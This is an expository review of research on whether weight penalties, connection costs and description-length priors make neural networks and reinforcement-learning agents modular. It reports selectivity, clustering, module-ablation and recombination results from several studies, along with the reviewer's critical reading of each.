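The main task that Qian and colleagues used splits into four parts with nothing in common, whereas an agent's components usually overlap. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a single network on five related arithmetic rules and measured how an L1 penalty changed what its weights contributed to each rule. The penalty made many weights far more specific to one rule, mostly in the deepest hidden layer, but it did not make the network's activity less correlated overall.

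### Five arithmetic rules in one network

The network receives two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must return the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule has its own seven output units, much as each of an agent's decision components produces its own score. The network has three fully connected hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, with no branch reserved for any rule. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks in each condition.

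To find out which weights matter for a rule, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in that rule's outputs:

$$S_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the output for rule $r$, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output without weight $q$. For each rule, Shi and colleagues then selected the highest-scoring quarter of the weights in each weight matrix, leaving out any with almost no effect. These weights form the rule's subnetwork, which the researchers call a functional token. One weight can belong to several subnetworks.

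The selectivity score $M$ measures how far the selected weights serve one rule each. After adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs, let $p_{r,q}$ be rule $r$'s share of the total importance of weight $q$. The selectivity of that weight is

$$z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

and $M$ is the average of $z_q$, with more important weights counting for more. A weight that serves only one rule has $z_q = 1$. A weight that serves two rules equally has 0.375, and one that serves all five equally has 0.

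### Where selectivity increased

In the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight matrices, the median $M$ was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 at L1 strength 5. The lower value falls between that of a weight shared equally by two rules and that of one shared equally by three. The higher value is what a weight would have if 95% of its importance were for one rule and 5% for another. Strength 1 gave 0.481 and strength 10 gave 0.874, so the effect levelled off. (These strengths are labels on the paper's own scale, where 5 means a coefficient of 1 in the training loss.)

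Those medians come from a faster scoring method, which uses the slope of the outputs to estimate the effect of removing a weight. Actually removing the weights gave the same pattern, in which $M$ rose in the second and third matrices up to strength 5 and then levelled off.

The selection step probably understates the difference. Without a penalty, a weight just outside the top quarter for some rule counts as irrelevant to that rule, which raises $M$. At strength 5, the subnetworks contain far less than a quarter of the weights, so the minimum score mostly determines which are selected, and this distortion should be small.

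The first matrix stayed largely shared at every penalty strength, although each of its weights was penalised most heavily. The penalty averages the absolute weights within each matrix. The first matrix has 4,200 weights and the next two have 90,000 each, so a weight in the first adds about 21 times as much to the penalty as an equal weight in the other two. All five rules start from the same two numbers, so they can use the same features near the input. Changing a weight in the first matrix could affect all five rules, while changing one in the deepest matrix would mostly affect one.

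Compared with L1, an L2 penalty with the same coefficient left larger subnetworks that performed their own rules less accurately, and $M$ was lower in the two deeper matrices. A penalty on the square roots of the absolute weights behaved much like L1. The L2 result fits the earlier point that L2 shrinks weights without removing them, but the same coefficient does not make the two penalties equally strong. At a weight of 0.1, the slope of the L1 penalty is five times that of the L2 penalty. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap.

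### What each subnetwork can do alone

Shi and colleagues also tested each subnetwork by setting all the other weights to zero. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, a subnetwork kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy on its own rule but was less accurate on the other rules. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and less accurate on their own rules. The smallest subnetwork for $a(a+b)$ contained about 1.1% of the network's weights.

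The fall in accuracy on the other rules is much weaker evidence of separation, because the test guarantees it. A weight leading into the output units for multiplication cannot change the output for addition, so it scores zero for addition and the addition subnetwork excludes it. Without these weights, the multiplication outputs are constant whatever happens in the hidden layers. The subnetwork would therefore fail at multiplication even if the two rules shared every hidden weight. $M$ avoids this problem because Shi and colleagues calculated it on the hidden-layer matrices.

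The researchers repeated the test with logical rules, with pairs of handwritten digits and in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each subnetwork again performed its own rule. All of these networks were trained with an L1 penalty, so the results extend the finding that such subnetworks exist but do not show that the penalty produced them.

In another experiment, the researchers connected subnetworks in new ways without retraining. To compute $a(a+b)$, they ran the addition subnetwork on $a$ and $b$, rounded its outputs to bits, and passed the result and $a$ to the multiplication subnetwork. A second arrangement computed $a^2$ and $ab$ separately, then added them. At strengths 5 and 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on this rule.

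That is good evidence that the subnetworks contain reusable functions. It is less informative about the penalty, because recombination also worked without one, using larger subnetworks. Each subnetwork ran as a separate copy of the network with its own set of weights switched off, so two subnetworks could work together even if they shared many weights in the original. The result therefore doesn't show that an engineer could edit addition in the original network without affecting multiplication.

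Shi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they multiplied one rule's loss by five during training. If the rules had been independent, the other four should have been unaffected. Emphasising multiplication or $a(a+b)$ improved average accuracy across all five rules. Emphasising either of the squares improved accuracy on that square but reduced average accuracy on the others, and emphasising addition made addition and the other rules worse. The rules therefore stayed linked through training even though all these networks had an L1 penalty. Without an unpenalised comparison, it is unclear whether the penalty weakened the links.

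### Selective weights and correlated activity

The penalty's effect on correlations between hidden units varied with the layer and the penalty's strength. At strength 1, more pairs of units in the first hidden layer had correlations near zero. At higher strengths, more pairs in the deeper layers had intermediate correlations instead. The analysis covered only four networks per condition, but there was no sign that activity became generally less correlated in the layers where weights became most selective.

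Variance also became concentrated in fewer directions. Shi and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the shares of variance along the principal directions. Its median across layers fell from 3.279 without a penalty to 2.280 at a penalty strength of 15. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from variance spread evenly over about 27 directions to about 10.

Weights can be selective even when units' activity is correlated, because $M$ depends on which outputs a weight affects, while correlation depends on when units are active. The results of the rules $a^2$ and $a(a+b)$ both tend to change with $a$, so a unit serving only the first rule can vary together with a unit serving only the second. Dorrell and colleagues found the same combination in their simpler networks, where separate units represented correlated factors.

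These figures, like total correlation across all units, mix pairs within one rule's subnetwork with pairs from different subnetworks, so they do not directly measure dependence between the rules.

### Connection costs and changing goals

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, simulated evolution to test an older idea from biology, that costly connections lead to modules. Their networks received patterns of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to classify them by whether each half contained one of a set of target patterns. Over 25,000 generations, networks that performed better left more offspring, with random mutations. In half of the experiments, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections.

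| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| A node that solves each half of the task perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

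The networks with a connection cost also performed better, with a median accuracy of 100% against 98% for those without. The experiments in the last two rows started with networks that had already mastered the first version of the task, so better initial performance does not explain why the networks with a connection cost adapted faster.

Unlike L1 or L2, this penalty is the same for weak and strong connections of equal length. It is closer to an L0 penalty that also accounts for length. Length was not essential, however. Penalising only the number of connections gave similar results, and Q still reached 0.35 when the researchers gave the inputs random positions.

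Some of the increase in modularity (Q) was unrelated to the task's division into parts. Q also rose, though less, on a problem that requires all eight pixels at once, and randomly generated networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular regardless of performance. Separation of the left and right inputs is better evidence of functional parts, but 44% of the trials with a connection cost did not produce it.

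Clune and colleagues compared their explanation with one from Kashtan and Alon (2005), who had evolved networks while repeatedly changing the goal. The goals shared the same subproblems but combined their answers differently. Networks became modular when the goal changed but not when it stayed fixed. An informal attempt to reproduce the 2005 result appeared to fail, but Clune and colleagues did get modular networks from changing goals in their own simulations. Penalising connections under a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing the goal at the most effective rate. Doing both produced more than either alone.

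Changing goals favour agents that are easy to modify. For example, an agent that must fetch a different key each week would benefit from a component that it can retrain quickly. A weight penalty does not reward this adaptability. A connection cost applies even if the agent never faces a new task, so any adaptability it produces is a side effect.

### Pruning, dropout and weight penalties in image classifiers

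Networks trained by gradient descent gave less consistent results. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. They compared L1 and L2 penalties with dropout, and also pruned each network, removing weights in stages until 90% were gone. An algorithm then divided each network into 12 groups of neurons, looking for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The measure of success is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

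$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections at its neurons. A lower n-cut means clearer groups. Dividing it by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside.

A network with a few strong weights can look clustered by chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared every trained network with its shuffled versions. For the digit classifiers, the table gives the average n-cut, the average for the shuffled versions, and how many of the five networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions.

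| Training | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02; shuffled 10.17; 5 of 5 | 8.88; shuffled 9.18; 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97; shuffled 10.30; 5 of 5 | 8.35; shuffled 9.25; 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06; shuffled 6.50; 0 of 5 | 10.06; shuffled 2.72; 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64; shuffled 9.39; 1 of 5 | 8.34; shuffled 8.60; 3 of 5 |

Pruning and dropout made these networks more clustered. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already found that n-cuts with and without dropout hardly overlapped (a lower n-cut means more clustering). Before pruning, the L1 penalty lowered the n-cut, but the trained networks were much less clustered than shuffled networks with the same weights. After pruning, the L1 networks were less clustered than those trained with no penalty, and only slightly more clustered than untrained networks, which had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4.

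The shuffled L1 networks probably have low values because they have few substantial weights. Shuffling such a network can leave small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest, whereas training keeps the remaining weights connected in a way that serves the task. L1 made the weights sparse but did not arrange them into groups.

The results for L2 depend on the type of network. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, all ten unpruned networks trained with L2 were more clustered than their shuffles, but none were after pruning. No network of this type trained with L1 was more clustered than its shuffles, with or without pruning. The results for fully connected L2 networks also involve some selection, because Filan and colleagues retrained networks whose n-cut was almost zero. The algorithm had found small, nearly disconnected groups in these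 networks, and they thought the result misrepresented the rest of the network.

L1 did better on a task with many related outputs. Given two numbers, $x$ and $y$, the network had to compute 512 polynomials made from the same few terms, such as $x^2$ and $x^2y^2$. After pruning, the L1 networks had clearer groups, with an average n-cut of 6.67, against 8.47 for their shuffled versions and 8.01 for trained networks without a penalty. But their predictions were much less accurate, with a test loss of 0.192, compared with 0.024 without a penalty.

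The polynomial task is more like the five-rule task of Shi and colleagues than digit classification is, which may explain part of the disagreement over L1. The measures also differ, because a weight can serve a single rule without belonging to a well-separated group of neurons. L1 could therefore raise $M$ while leaving the n-cut high.

Even the clearest groups in the table are strongly connected to one another. An n-cut of 8.34 means that, on average, about 70% of the connection strength at a group's neurons leads to other groups, compared with about 86% in untrained networks. An engineer who replaced one of these groups would have to preserve most of its connections to the rest of the network.

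### Penalties that depend on distance

Liu and colleagues called their method of penalising long connections and swapping neurons "brain-inspired modular training". A later experiment helps separate the effect of distance from that of an ordinary L1 penalty. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained networks of spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits. In some networks, training could adjust each neuron's position, and pulses took longer to reach more distant neurons.

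The researchers compared three groups of networks. Two used an ordinary L1 penalty, one with positions and one without, and the third had positions and used an L1 penalty scaled by distance. They ran 20 versions of each. Modularity rose steadily with the strength of the penalty only when the penalty depended on distance. In the other two groups, it peaked before the strongest setting. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy.

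Hidden neurons that received similar sound frequencies tended to end up near one another, so a neuron's position was informative about its function. But Mészáros and colleagues found this pattern even with a weak ordinary L1 penalty, and a neuron's preferred input is little guide to whether the network can do without it. A distance penalty organises the wiring more reliably than ordinary L1, but the modules it produces still need a functional test, as Liu and colleagues' modular-addition network showed.

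### Separate wiring and separate function

Clune and colleagues evolved networks with a median Q of 0.42. In Béna and Goodman's two-halves design, a network with that Q would have about 9% of the possible cross-connections, far above the 1% threshold for specialisation on two of Béna and Goodman's three measures. Yet 39% of the evolved networks had nodes that perfectly solved the two halves of their task. Evidently, networks with the same Q can specialise to different degrees, depending on the task and the training method.

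Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with functions and looked for the weights that perform each one. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask on data for only one function, with a penalty that encouraged it to remove every weight the function did not need. The remaining weights are the module for that function.

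In the first task, the network added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. Both operations used the same output units. The researchers measured the overlap between the two masks by dividing the number of shared weights either by the number in the union of the masks or by the number in the smaller mask. Using both measures helps when modules differ in size, and here multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used the same 100 plus 280 others, the first measure would be 0.26 and the second would be 1.

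Addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. With only the addition weights in place, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network (an LSTM) tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. Both operations used the same outputs, so this test does not have the built-in failure of the subnetwork test on the five arithmetic rules.

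A second task required the network to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The feedforward network processed one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other pair. Its accuracy under different masks was as follows.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
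| All except those needed for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Only those needed for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |

The most informative results are the 94% and 92% accuracies, which show that the network can still compute one sum correctly most of the time without the weights for the other. This is close to the repair test for a decision component. The recurrent network separated the sums even more clearly, with 99% or 100% accuracy on the remaining sum.

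The network had therefore learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They regard this lack of reuse as a defect, because a shared adder would have learned from both pairs. But duplication is useful to an engineer who wants to change one sum without affecting the other.

A complexity penalty might remove this advantage by favouring one adder for both sums, much as it favoured design A for the grid agent. The experiment did not test this, because it was designed to locate functions in trained networks, not to compare weight penalties.

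Training on a task with separate subproblems also seems to encourage neurons to form clearer groups, but does not guarantee it. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images that each joined two narrowed digits. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to identify their shared value. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second version requires the network to read both digits, so it should encourage the network to process them separately. After pruning, networks trained on this version had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled versions. For matching digits, the gap was only 0.11. With clothing images, the networks for independently chosen items again differed more from their shuffled versions, but their n-cut was slightly higher than that of the networks for matching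 items.

### Does modularity explain why regularisation helps?

A popular argument in online discussions of AI safety links all of these findings. Its proponents say that regularisation, including L1, L2 and dropout, makes networks modular by discouraging connections between neurons. Modular networks generalise better, they argue, so modularity explains why regularisation improves performance on new data. They cite the image-classifier results for the first step and the evolution experiments for the second.

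The first step is too general. Dropout made fully connected classifiers more clustered, but had little or no such effect on small convolutional networks. L1 did not make the image classifiers more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves, and the effect of L2 varied with the architecture and with pruning. Filan and colleagues describe the effects of L1 and L2 as "irregular". The five-rule experiment supports the narrower claim that L1 can make weights more specific to one function when a network has several functions to learn.

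Modular networks do sometimes adapt faster. Networks evolved with a connection cost took 3 generations to handle a new combination of familiar subproblems, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. This difference cannot be attributed to modularity alone, because a connection cost has other effects. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that it also produces hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules, and that hierarchy improves adaptability even after controlling for modularity. Networks with a connection cost also have fewer connections for evolution to adjust.

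Adapting to a new combination is also different from doing well on new examples of the same task, which is the usual purpose of weight penalties. Filan and colleagues tested more directly whether clustering helps with new examples by making networks clustered without the usual regularisers. Before training, they strengthened the weights within ten random groups of neurons and weakened those between groups. In the pruned digit classifiers, this lowered the average n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75, a much larger change than dropout or L2 produced. The much clearer groups did not improve generalisation, as test accuracy went from 98.4% to 98.3%, although it had little room to rise. The clothing classifiers had more room, and their test accuracy also stayed almost the same, at 89.3% instead of 89.4%.

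In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clustered than every one of their shuffled versions. Most networks that failed to learn the labels were not. Clustering in these cases came from fitting the training data and did not require a pattern that generalises.

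Functional specialisation is not sufficient for generalisation either. Csordás and colleagues examined networks trained to translate written commands into sequences of actions, using a dataset that tests unfamiliar combinations of known commands. The networks had learned weights specific to particular combinations, even though the same rules governed all combinations. An agent with such components could pass a test of specialisation in familiar situations but fail in a new one that required combining the components differently.

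## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

In the arithmetic networks of Shi and colleagues, each rule had its own outputs and could always produce its answer. An agent makes only one move at a time, so its decision components have to compete. Soligo and colleagues trained such agents with a connection cost, then disabled the modules that formed. Their work is the most direct test so far of whether penalising weights separates an agent's decision components.

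### Training the grid agents

The experiments used three tasks. The first is the key-fetching task on the four-by-four grid. In the second, the agent must reach a goal on a grid of the same size while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is the obstacle task on a three-by-three-by-two grid, with forward and backward moves added. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. An episode ends after a collision, the wrong key or 100 steps.

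The policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned by PPO. The penalty applied to this network but not to the second network that PPO uses to estimate returns:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1 + (d_{ij} - 0.95)\,|w_{ij}|\big)$$

Adjacent layers are a distance of 1 apart, and each layer is about 1 wide, so $d_{ij}$ runs from 1 to about 1.41. A weight of 1 adds 0.05 to the sum if it joins two aligned neurons and 0.38 if it crosses the full width. Because of the logarithm, two weak connections add more than one strong one, but this matters mainly at long range. Two weights of 1 add 16% more than a single weight of 2 when they cross the full width, but only 2% more when they join aligned neurons.

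At regular intervals, the algorithm takes the ten most strongly connected neurons in each layer, tries each one in every other position in that layer, and makes the swap that lowers the penalty most. This lets important connections become short instead of disappearing. The penalty starts only after a fifth of training, when the agent has learned something useful. After 4 million steps, the researchers pruned every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer, along with neurons that had almost no connections left. They then trained the agent for another 2 million steps without the penalty.

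### What the penalty separated

As the penalty grew stronger, separate pathways appeared first in the second and third layers of weights, while the first layer stayed shared. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their arithmetic networks. Relocation also rearranged the inputs and outputs, placing horizontal coordinates near the left and right actions and vertical coordinates near the up and down actions.

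To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues grouped neurons by their connections and merged neighbouring groups whenever that raised the sum of two scores. One score, isolation, is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

The other score measures how closely these groups match a second grouping, based only on which neurons' activations are correlated. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Between the weakest and strongest penalties, average isolation over the three tasks rose from 0.78 to 0.95, and the match with the activation groups rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The absolute values are inflated because the algorithm chose the groups to maximise them, but it did so at every penalty strength, so the increase is informative. The match score doesn't measure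 how strong the correlations are, so neurons in different modules could still be substantially correlated.

By the time modules appeared, the return had fallen by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task and 12.5% in the 3D version, but by only 0.8% in the key task. Compared with networks trained without the penalty, these networks had 90.5%, 96.5% and 89% fewer parameters, respectively, and took 17% longer to train.

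The obstacle tasks probably suffered more because avoiding a collision requires both coordinates. An obstacle one column to the right is dangerous in the agent's row but harmless three rows up, and a horizontal module that reads only horizontal positions cannot distinguish the two cases. At high penalties the modules in these tasks became fully separate, but the networks relied increasingly on the goal's position and less on the obstacles'. Still higher penalties left the goal as the only input in use, and eventually the return collapsed. Part of the independence thus came from discarding information that a good policy needs. In the key task, both modules kept using the identity of the target key throughout.

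A small network does not necessarily contain separate components. Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play Pong, where the paddle moves along one axis. Some agents trained with the penalty achieved a perfect score using 37 parameters, compared with 435 without it, and these 37 formed a single module. Agents can also learn to use few neurons without being penalised for using more. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that learned from fixed random image features used only 1 to 11 neurons for Pong and about 42 for Space Invaders.

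### Disabling one module

Soligo and colleagues tested what the modules did by changing the modules' parameters in three example networks and running 10,000 episodes after each change. In one test, they set all of a module's parameters to −50, intending to disable it. In the other, they reversed the sign of every parameter in the module so that its output would be wrong.

| Agent and original success rate | Module | Moves on its axis, before and after disabling | Success rate with module disabled | Success rate with signs reversed |
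|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, 77% | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 53% | 39% |
| | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 45% | 9% |
| | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 40% | 14% |
| Keys, strong penalty, 94% | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 35% | 14% |
| | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 39% | 8% |
| Keys, weak penalty, 99% | Up/down | 50% → 5% | 40% | 57% |
| | Left/right | 50% → 28% | 16% | 49% |

Soligo and colleagues highlight two results: disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in the 3D agent, and disabling one cut vertical moves by 95% in the strongly penalised key agent. Disabling the 3D agent's up/down module cut up and down moves less, by 72%. In the weakly penalised key agent, disabling one module cut vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42% (44% when calculated from the frequencies in the table).

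These drops confirm which axis each module controls but are weaker evidence of independence. Each module includes the output neurons for its axis, so disabling it will tend to suppress those moves however the hidden neurons are arranged. An engineer needs to know whether the other module still works when one is disabled.

Soligo and colleagues argue that penalising the complexity of the weights makes an agent's modules less dependent on one another, because in the obstacle tasks a smaller proportion of moves ended in failure after they disabled a module. But the episodes also became much longer. When they disabled the forward/backward module in the 3D agent, failures fell from about 9% of moves to 2.4%, but the average episode grew from roughly 3 moves to 25, and the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to 60%. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since an agent that can hardly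 move forward or backward will often miss a goal in another layer of the grid, however well its other modules work.

The key task offers better evidence. With the vertical module disabled, the strongly penalised agent still made a few vertical moves, presumably with little vertical guidance. About 12.6% of them reached the right key and 1.4% ended in failure, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the horizontal module had stopped working too, those moves should have hit the wrong key about as often as the right one. The high ratio suggests that the horizontal module was still lining the agent up with the right key. Disabling the horizontal module gave a similar ratio of 10 to 1 for the remaining horizontal moves. In the weakly penalised agent, the ratio for the remaining vertical moves was only about 3 to 1. A stronger penalty therefore seems to have made the components more separable in function as well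 as in wiring, although this comparison rests on one network at each strength and has no unpenalised baseline.

Reversing a module's signs revealed a dependence between modules that no weight penalty would remove. When the up/down module in the strongly penalised key agent was reversed, vertical moves rose from 51% to 99% of the total, so the intact horizontal module was hardly ever used. The two modules compete for every move through the softmax function, which also links their gradients during training. An engineer could repair the faulty module without changing the other, but the fault would disable both until then.

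### Distance, relocation and sparsity

Soligo and colleagues removed the distance weighting and the relocation of neurons in turn to find out which part of the method produced the modules. Using both produced the clearest modules. At equal returns, each technique made modules more isolated, but the benefit shrank as the penalty grew, probably because a very sparse network has few connections left between its modules wherever its neurons are. A strong enough ordinary sparsity penalty can therefore produce much of the separation in wiring.

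Distance weighting improved the match between wiring and activity, and more so at higher penalties, but relocation did not. Relocation mainly limited the damage to performance by letting the network keep important connections that had started out long. The logarithm also mattered, since at the same return L1 produced modules that were less isolated and matched the activation groups less well. The study did not test L2 penalties on agents.

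### A simple policy to guide a complex one

A designer can also penalise the weights of one component and use it to guide another. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, gave an agent two policies for a family of related tasks. The control policy chooses the actions and learns to earn reward while staying close to a default policy. The default policy learns to imitate the control policy using weights with a short description:

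$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu}\big[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0^{w})\big] + D\big(\nu(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the control policy, $\pi_0^w$ is the default policy with weights $w$, and $\nu$ is the learned distribution of those weights. The second term is Hinton and van Camp's description length, with a prior $p$ concentrated near zero. In practice, training multiplies the default policy's weights by random noise and favours as much noise as possible while the default policy still imitates the control policy accurately. Weights that contribute little receive so much noise that the default policy stops using them.

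One experiment used four connected rooms on an 11-by-11 grid. In the first phase, the goal always appeared in one of two rooms. The researchers then reset the control policy, kept the default policy and moved the goals to the other two rooms. In a second experiment, a signal that had marked the location with the reward began marking the location without it. The table gives the regret after each change, in thousands. Regret is the total reward the agent missed compared with an ideal agent, so lower is better.

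| Agent | New goals | Reversed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Control policy only | 125 | 88 |
| Control policy only, with the weight penalty | 148 | 82 |
| Both policies, no weight penalty | 177 | 104 |
| Both policies, goal hidden from the default policy | 123 | 77 |
| Both policies, weight penalty on the default policy | 108 | 51 |

The standard errors range from 11 to 29, so the advantage over hiding the goal by hand is uncertain. The advantage over an unpenalised default policy is clearer, at least for new goals. Penalising the weights of an agent with only one policy did not reliably help.

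The weight penalty worked by changing what information the default policy used. The default and control policies received the same inputs, but the penalised default policy learned to ignore the goal and the previous reward. It kept only behaviour useful for many goals, such as heading for the nearest door. Without the penalty, the default policy used both of these inputs and copied the control policy almost exactly, including its tendency to go to the old goals.

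The method also helped simulated bodies learn several tasks at once. Regret was about 10% lower than a standard agent's for a two-legged walker and 6% lower for a cart balancing a pole. The walker's default policy ignored the current task and several measures of velocity. Hiding these inputs by hand recovered only part of the benefit, so the penalty must also have changed how the default policy processed the inputs it kept.

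### Different roles are not independence

Moskovitz and colleagues show that a complexity penalty can give two components, a control policy and a default policy, different roles, but not that it makes them less dependent on each other overall. The two policies had separate networks from the start, so the penalty did not cause that separation. Each policy also depended on the other's outputs during training, because the default policy imitated the control policy while the control policy stayed close to the default.

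Comparing the two policies' behaviour doesn't show whether they are independent either. Their action probabilities differed most at the doorways, where the control policy used the goal's direction and the default policy, which had stopped using the goal, chose almost at random. But two policies can differ greatly and still be completely dependent. If one always chose the opposite of the other, the divergence between them would be as large as possible, yet anyone who knew one choice would know the other.

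The penalty did remove one kind of shared information. At a doorway, the default policy's choice carries almost no information about the current goal, which determines what the control policy does. The penalty also shortens the default policy's description, which lowers the maximum description length the two policies can share. Most of what remains in the default policy is probably still shared, because it learned by imitating the control policy.

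In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (the published version of *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring functional dependence by removing each policy in turn. They trained an agent to reach whichever of two goals a signal identified, with one goal coming up more often. With both policies, the agent followed the signal. Without the control policy, it always went to the more frequent goal, so the default policy could act alone, but only habitually.

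In another simulation, the default policy interfered with the control policy. The agent first earned rewards for pressing a lever, and later received them whether or not it pressed. The longer it had trained under the first arrangement, the more slowly it stopped pressing. By then the default policy had learned to press, and the penalty for differing from it directly slowed the change in the control policy. Removing the default policy weakened this effect. The two policies were clearly not separately modifiable, since what one had learned slowed the retraining of the other.

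The division of roles was not reliable either. In a two-stage gambling task, Moskovitz and colleagues found settings in which the control policy took the task's structure into account while the default policy simply repeated rewarded choices, but they had to choose these settings carefully. Over much of the range they explored, both policies mixed the two strategies, and either strategy could dominate in either policy.

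### Making behaviour simple

Penalties on the complexity of behaviour can increase dependence between an agent's decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* replaces the ordinary reward $r_t$ with

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big[\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\phi(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau:t-1})\big]$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the chosen action in the current situation and $\phi$ is a sequence model's prediction of that action from the last $\tau$ actions. The agent earns more when its past moves make its next one easy to predict. A second version of the algorithm replaces the prediction with the number of extra bits that a standard file-compression program needs to store the new action.

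In a navigation task, the shortest path to the goal repeated moves up and to the right in a regular pattern. A standard agent wandered among several paths, but agents trained for simple sequences preferred the shortest one because its pattern was easy to compress. In a regular pattern, earlier moves help predict later ones, and this kind of dependence would make the grid agent harder to repair. For example, if an agent always alternates between up and right, its last move carries one bit of information about the next, which is enough to predict it exactly. The last move carries no information about the next if the agent instead chooses between the two directions at random with equal probability.

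The file-compression version can also link different joints of a robot. It compresses the values for all the joints as one string, so the compressed string can be shorter when one joint repeats another's recent value. The agents often learned well with this version, matching or beating a standard algorithm on eight simulated control tasks.

With the learned sequence model, a simulated walker behaved even more simply, holding one of its joints at a constant setting throughout. That setting is statistically independent of everything else, but only because the agent has stopped making that decision. On several running and walking tasks, the sequence-model version achieved about three-quarters of the return of the file-compression version. Neither version penalised the policy's weights, and the researchers left a penalty on the sequence model's weights to future work.

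### Charging sub-policies for information

Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, built agents from several complete sub-policies and penalised the information that each one took from the current situation. Sub-policy $k$ encodes the situation $s$ as a noisy code $z_k$, and its information cost is the divergence of that code from a standard bell curve:

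$$\mathcal{L}_k = D\big(p(z_k \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

A sub-policy that uses no information about the situation incurs no penalty. Goyal and colleagues point out that this penalty alone cannot stop two sub-policies from specialising in the same situations. Each would keep its own penalty low, and differing from the other would not reduce it.

They therefore added competition. The share of control that each sub-policy receives, and its share of the reward, grows with the amount of information it reads:

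$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{\mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{L}_j}}, \qquad r_k = \alpha_k\, r$$

If one sub-policy reads 2 nats and another reads none, the first receives 88% of the reward and the second 12%. A sub-policy therefore benefits from reading a lot in situations where it can earn a good reward, and little elsewhere. A further term discourages any one sub-policy from always taking control.

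The sub-policies specialised to some degree. When four of them controlled a simulated human figure that imitated walks, jumps and flips, each tended to take over in different situations and to propose different actions. In a maze, a four-legged robot controlled this way reached one of three possible goals in 68% of attempts and one of ten in 40%. When a separate network chose among the sub-policies instead, the success rates were 21% and 11%.

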